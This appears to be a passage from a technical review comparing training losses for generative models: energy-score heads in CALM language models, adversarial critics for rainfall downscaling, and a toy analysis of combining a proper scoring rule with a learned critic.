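Shao and colleagues found that the energy-score head ended up performing better than both alternatives they tested. A diffusion head was clearly worse and needed many passes. A flow-matching head learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality, although it came close to its best within four passes. They did not test an adversarial head. They also confirmed that strict propriety matters. When they set the power to 2, at which the energy score no longer responds to spread, BrierLM fell to zero.

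At equal quality, CALM saved only a modest amount of computation. The largest CALM scored 8.53 with 19.5 × 10²⁰ training operations, and an ordinary transformer scored 8.98 with 22.5 × 10²⁰. CALM needed 37% fewer operations per generated token. When each vector held only one token, CALM used more computation than the ordinary model and did worse, so the benefit came from compressing the text, not from replacing maximum likelihood.

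Plain distance works here because Shao and colleagues added noise while training the compression network, so that nearby vectors decode to the same tokens. The noise raised BrierLM from 3.99 to 4.70 in their tests. The frozen image encoders serve a similar purpose. In both cases, a network learns which differences matter before the generator starts training, so the loss stays fixed.

### Rainfall and downscaling

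Among weather variables, a critic seems most attractive for rain, because averaging turns scattered showers into drizzle. The rainfall model by Ravuri and colleagues already combined critics with a second loss, but that loss used only the average of several forecasts and so did not reward the right spread.

*Global spatio-temporal downscaling of ERA5 precipitation through generative AI* (2024) evaluates spateGAN-ERA5, a GAN that adds local detail to coarse rainfall maps. Its CRPS was 0.018 over Germany and 0.013 over Australia, compared with 0.023 and 0.015 for RainFARM, a statistical method that adds random fine detail. For the United States, the published figures are 0.2 for spateGAN-ERA5 and 0.024 for RainFARM, but the 0.2 is probably a misprint for 0.02.

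These results show that an adversarial downscaler can produce useful ensembles, but the two methods differ in far more than their loss, so the comparison can't isolate what a critic adds to a CRPS or energy loss. CRPS also rewards both sharpness and calibration, so a lower value could come from either. The speech experiment is more informative about combining a critic with a score, but its listeners rated naturalness, and a voice can sound natural while varying less than real speech does.

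### What a combined loss does to the optimum

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave combining scoring rules with adversarial training to future work. In theory the two are compatible, because an exact adversarial divergence is smallest when the forecasts match the truth. Adding it to a strictly proper score with a positive weight w therefore leaves the true distribution as the only optimum, as adding a second proper score would. This holds even if the critic is not given the past, because forecasts that are correct for every past also produce the correct distribution of maps when pooled over all pasts.

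A learned critic does not supply the exact divergence. Suppose the outcomes are standard normal, the forecasts are normal with the correct spread and mean μ, and the critic is c(x) = ψx. Near μ = 0 the CRPS has slope 0.56μ. With steps of size h, the updates are

μ_new = μ − h(0.56μ − wψ),  ψ_new = ψ − hμ.

If the critic's slope stays at a wrong value ψ, the forecasts settle at μ ≈ 1.8wψ instead of 0. For w = 0.1 and ψ = 0.5, that is an error of 0.09 standard deviations, which training with the score alone would have removed.

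The score does help with the cycling. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about √(1 − 0.56h + wh²) on average. With h = 0.1 and w = 1, about a tenth of the distance remains after 100 steps. With the critic alone, the distance grows by 64% over the same number of steps. If w is raised to 10, the critic dominates again and the distance grows about ninefold.

How much the score stabilises the critic depends on how steeply the score rises with the error. This steepness is 0.56 for an error in the mean. The energy score rises far more gently when correlation between neighbouring grid points is missing, so it stabilises the critic much less. The score therefore helps least with instability when the critic is learning fine texture, which is the main reason to add a critic.

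Choosing w is also difficult. A held-out score can again show when to stop training, which an adversarial loss cannot do. But if the score hardly responds to texture, using it to choose w will tend to favour a value near zero, even if the critic improves the maps. Gritsenko and colleagues learned from listeners that the critics were worth keeping, since their automatic measure had not improved.
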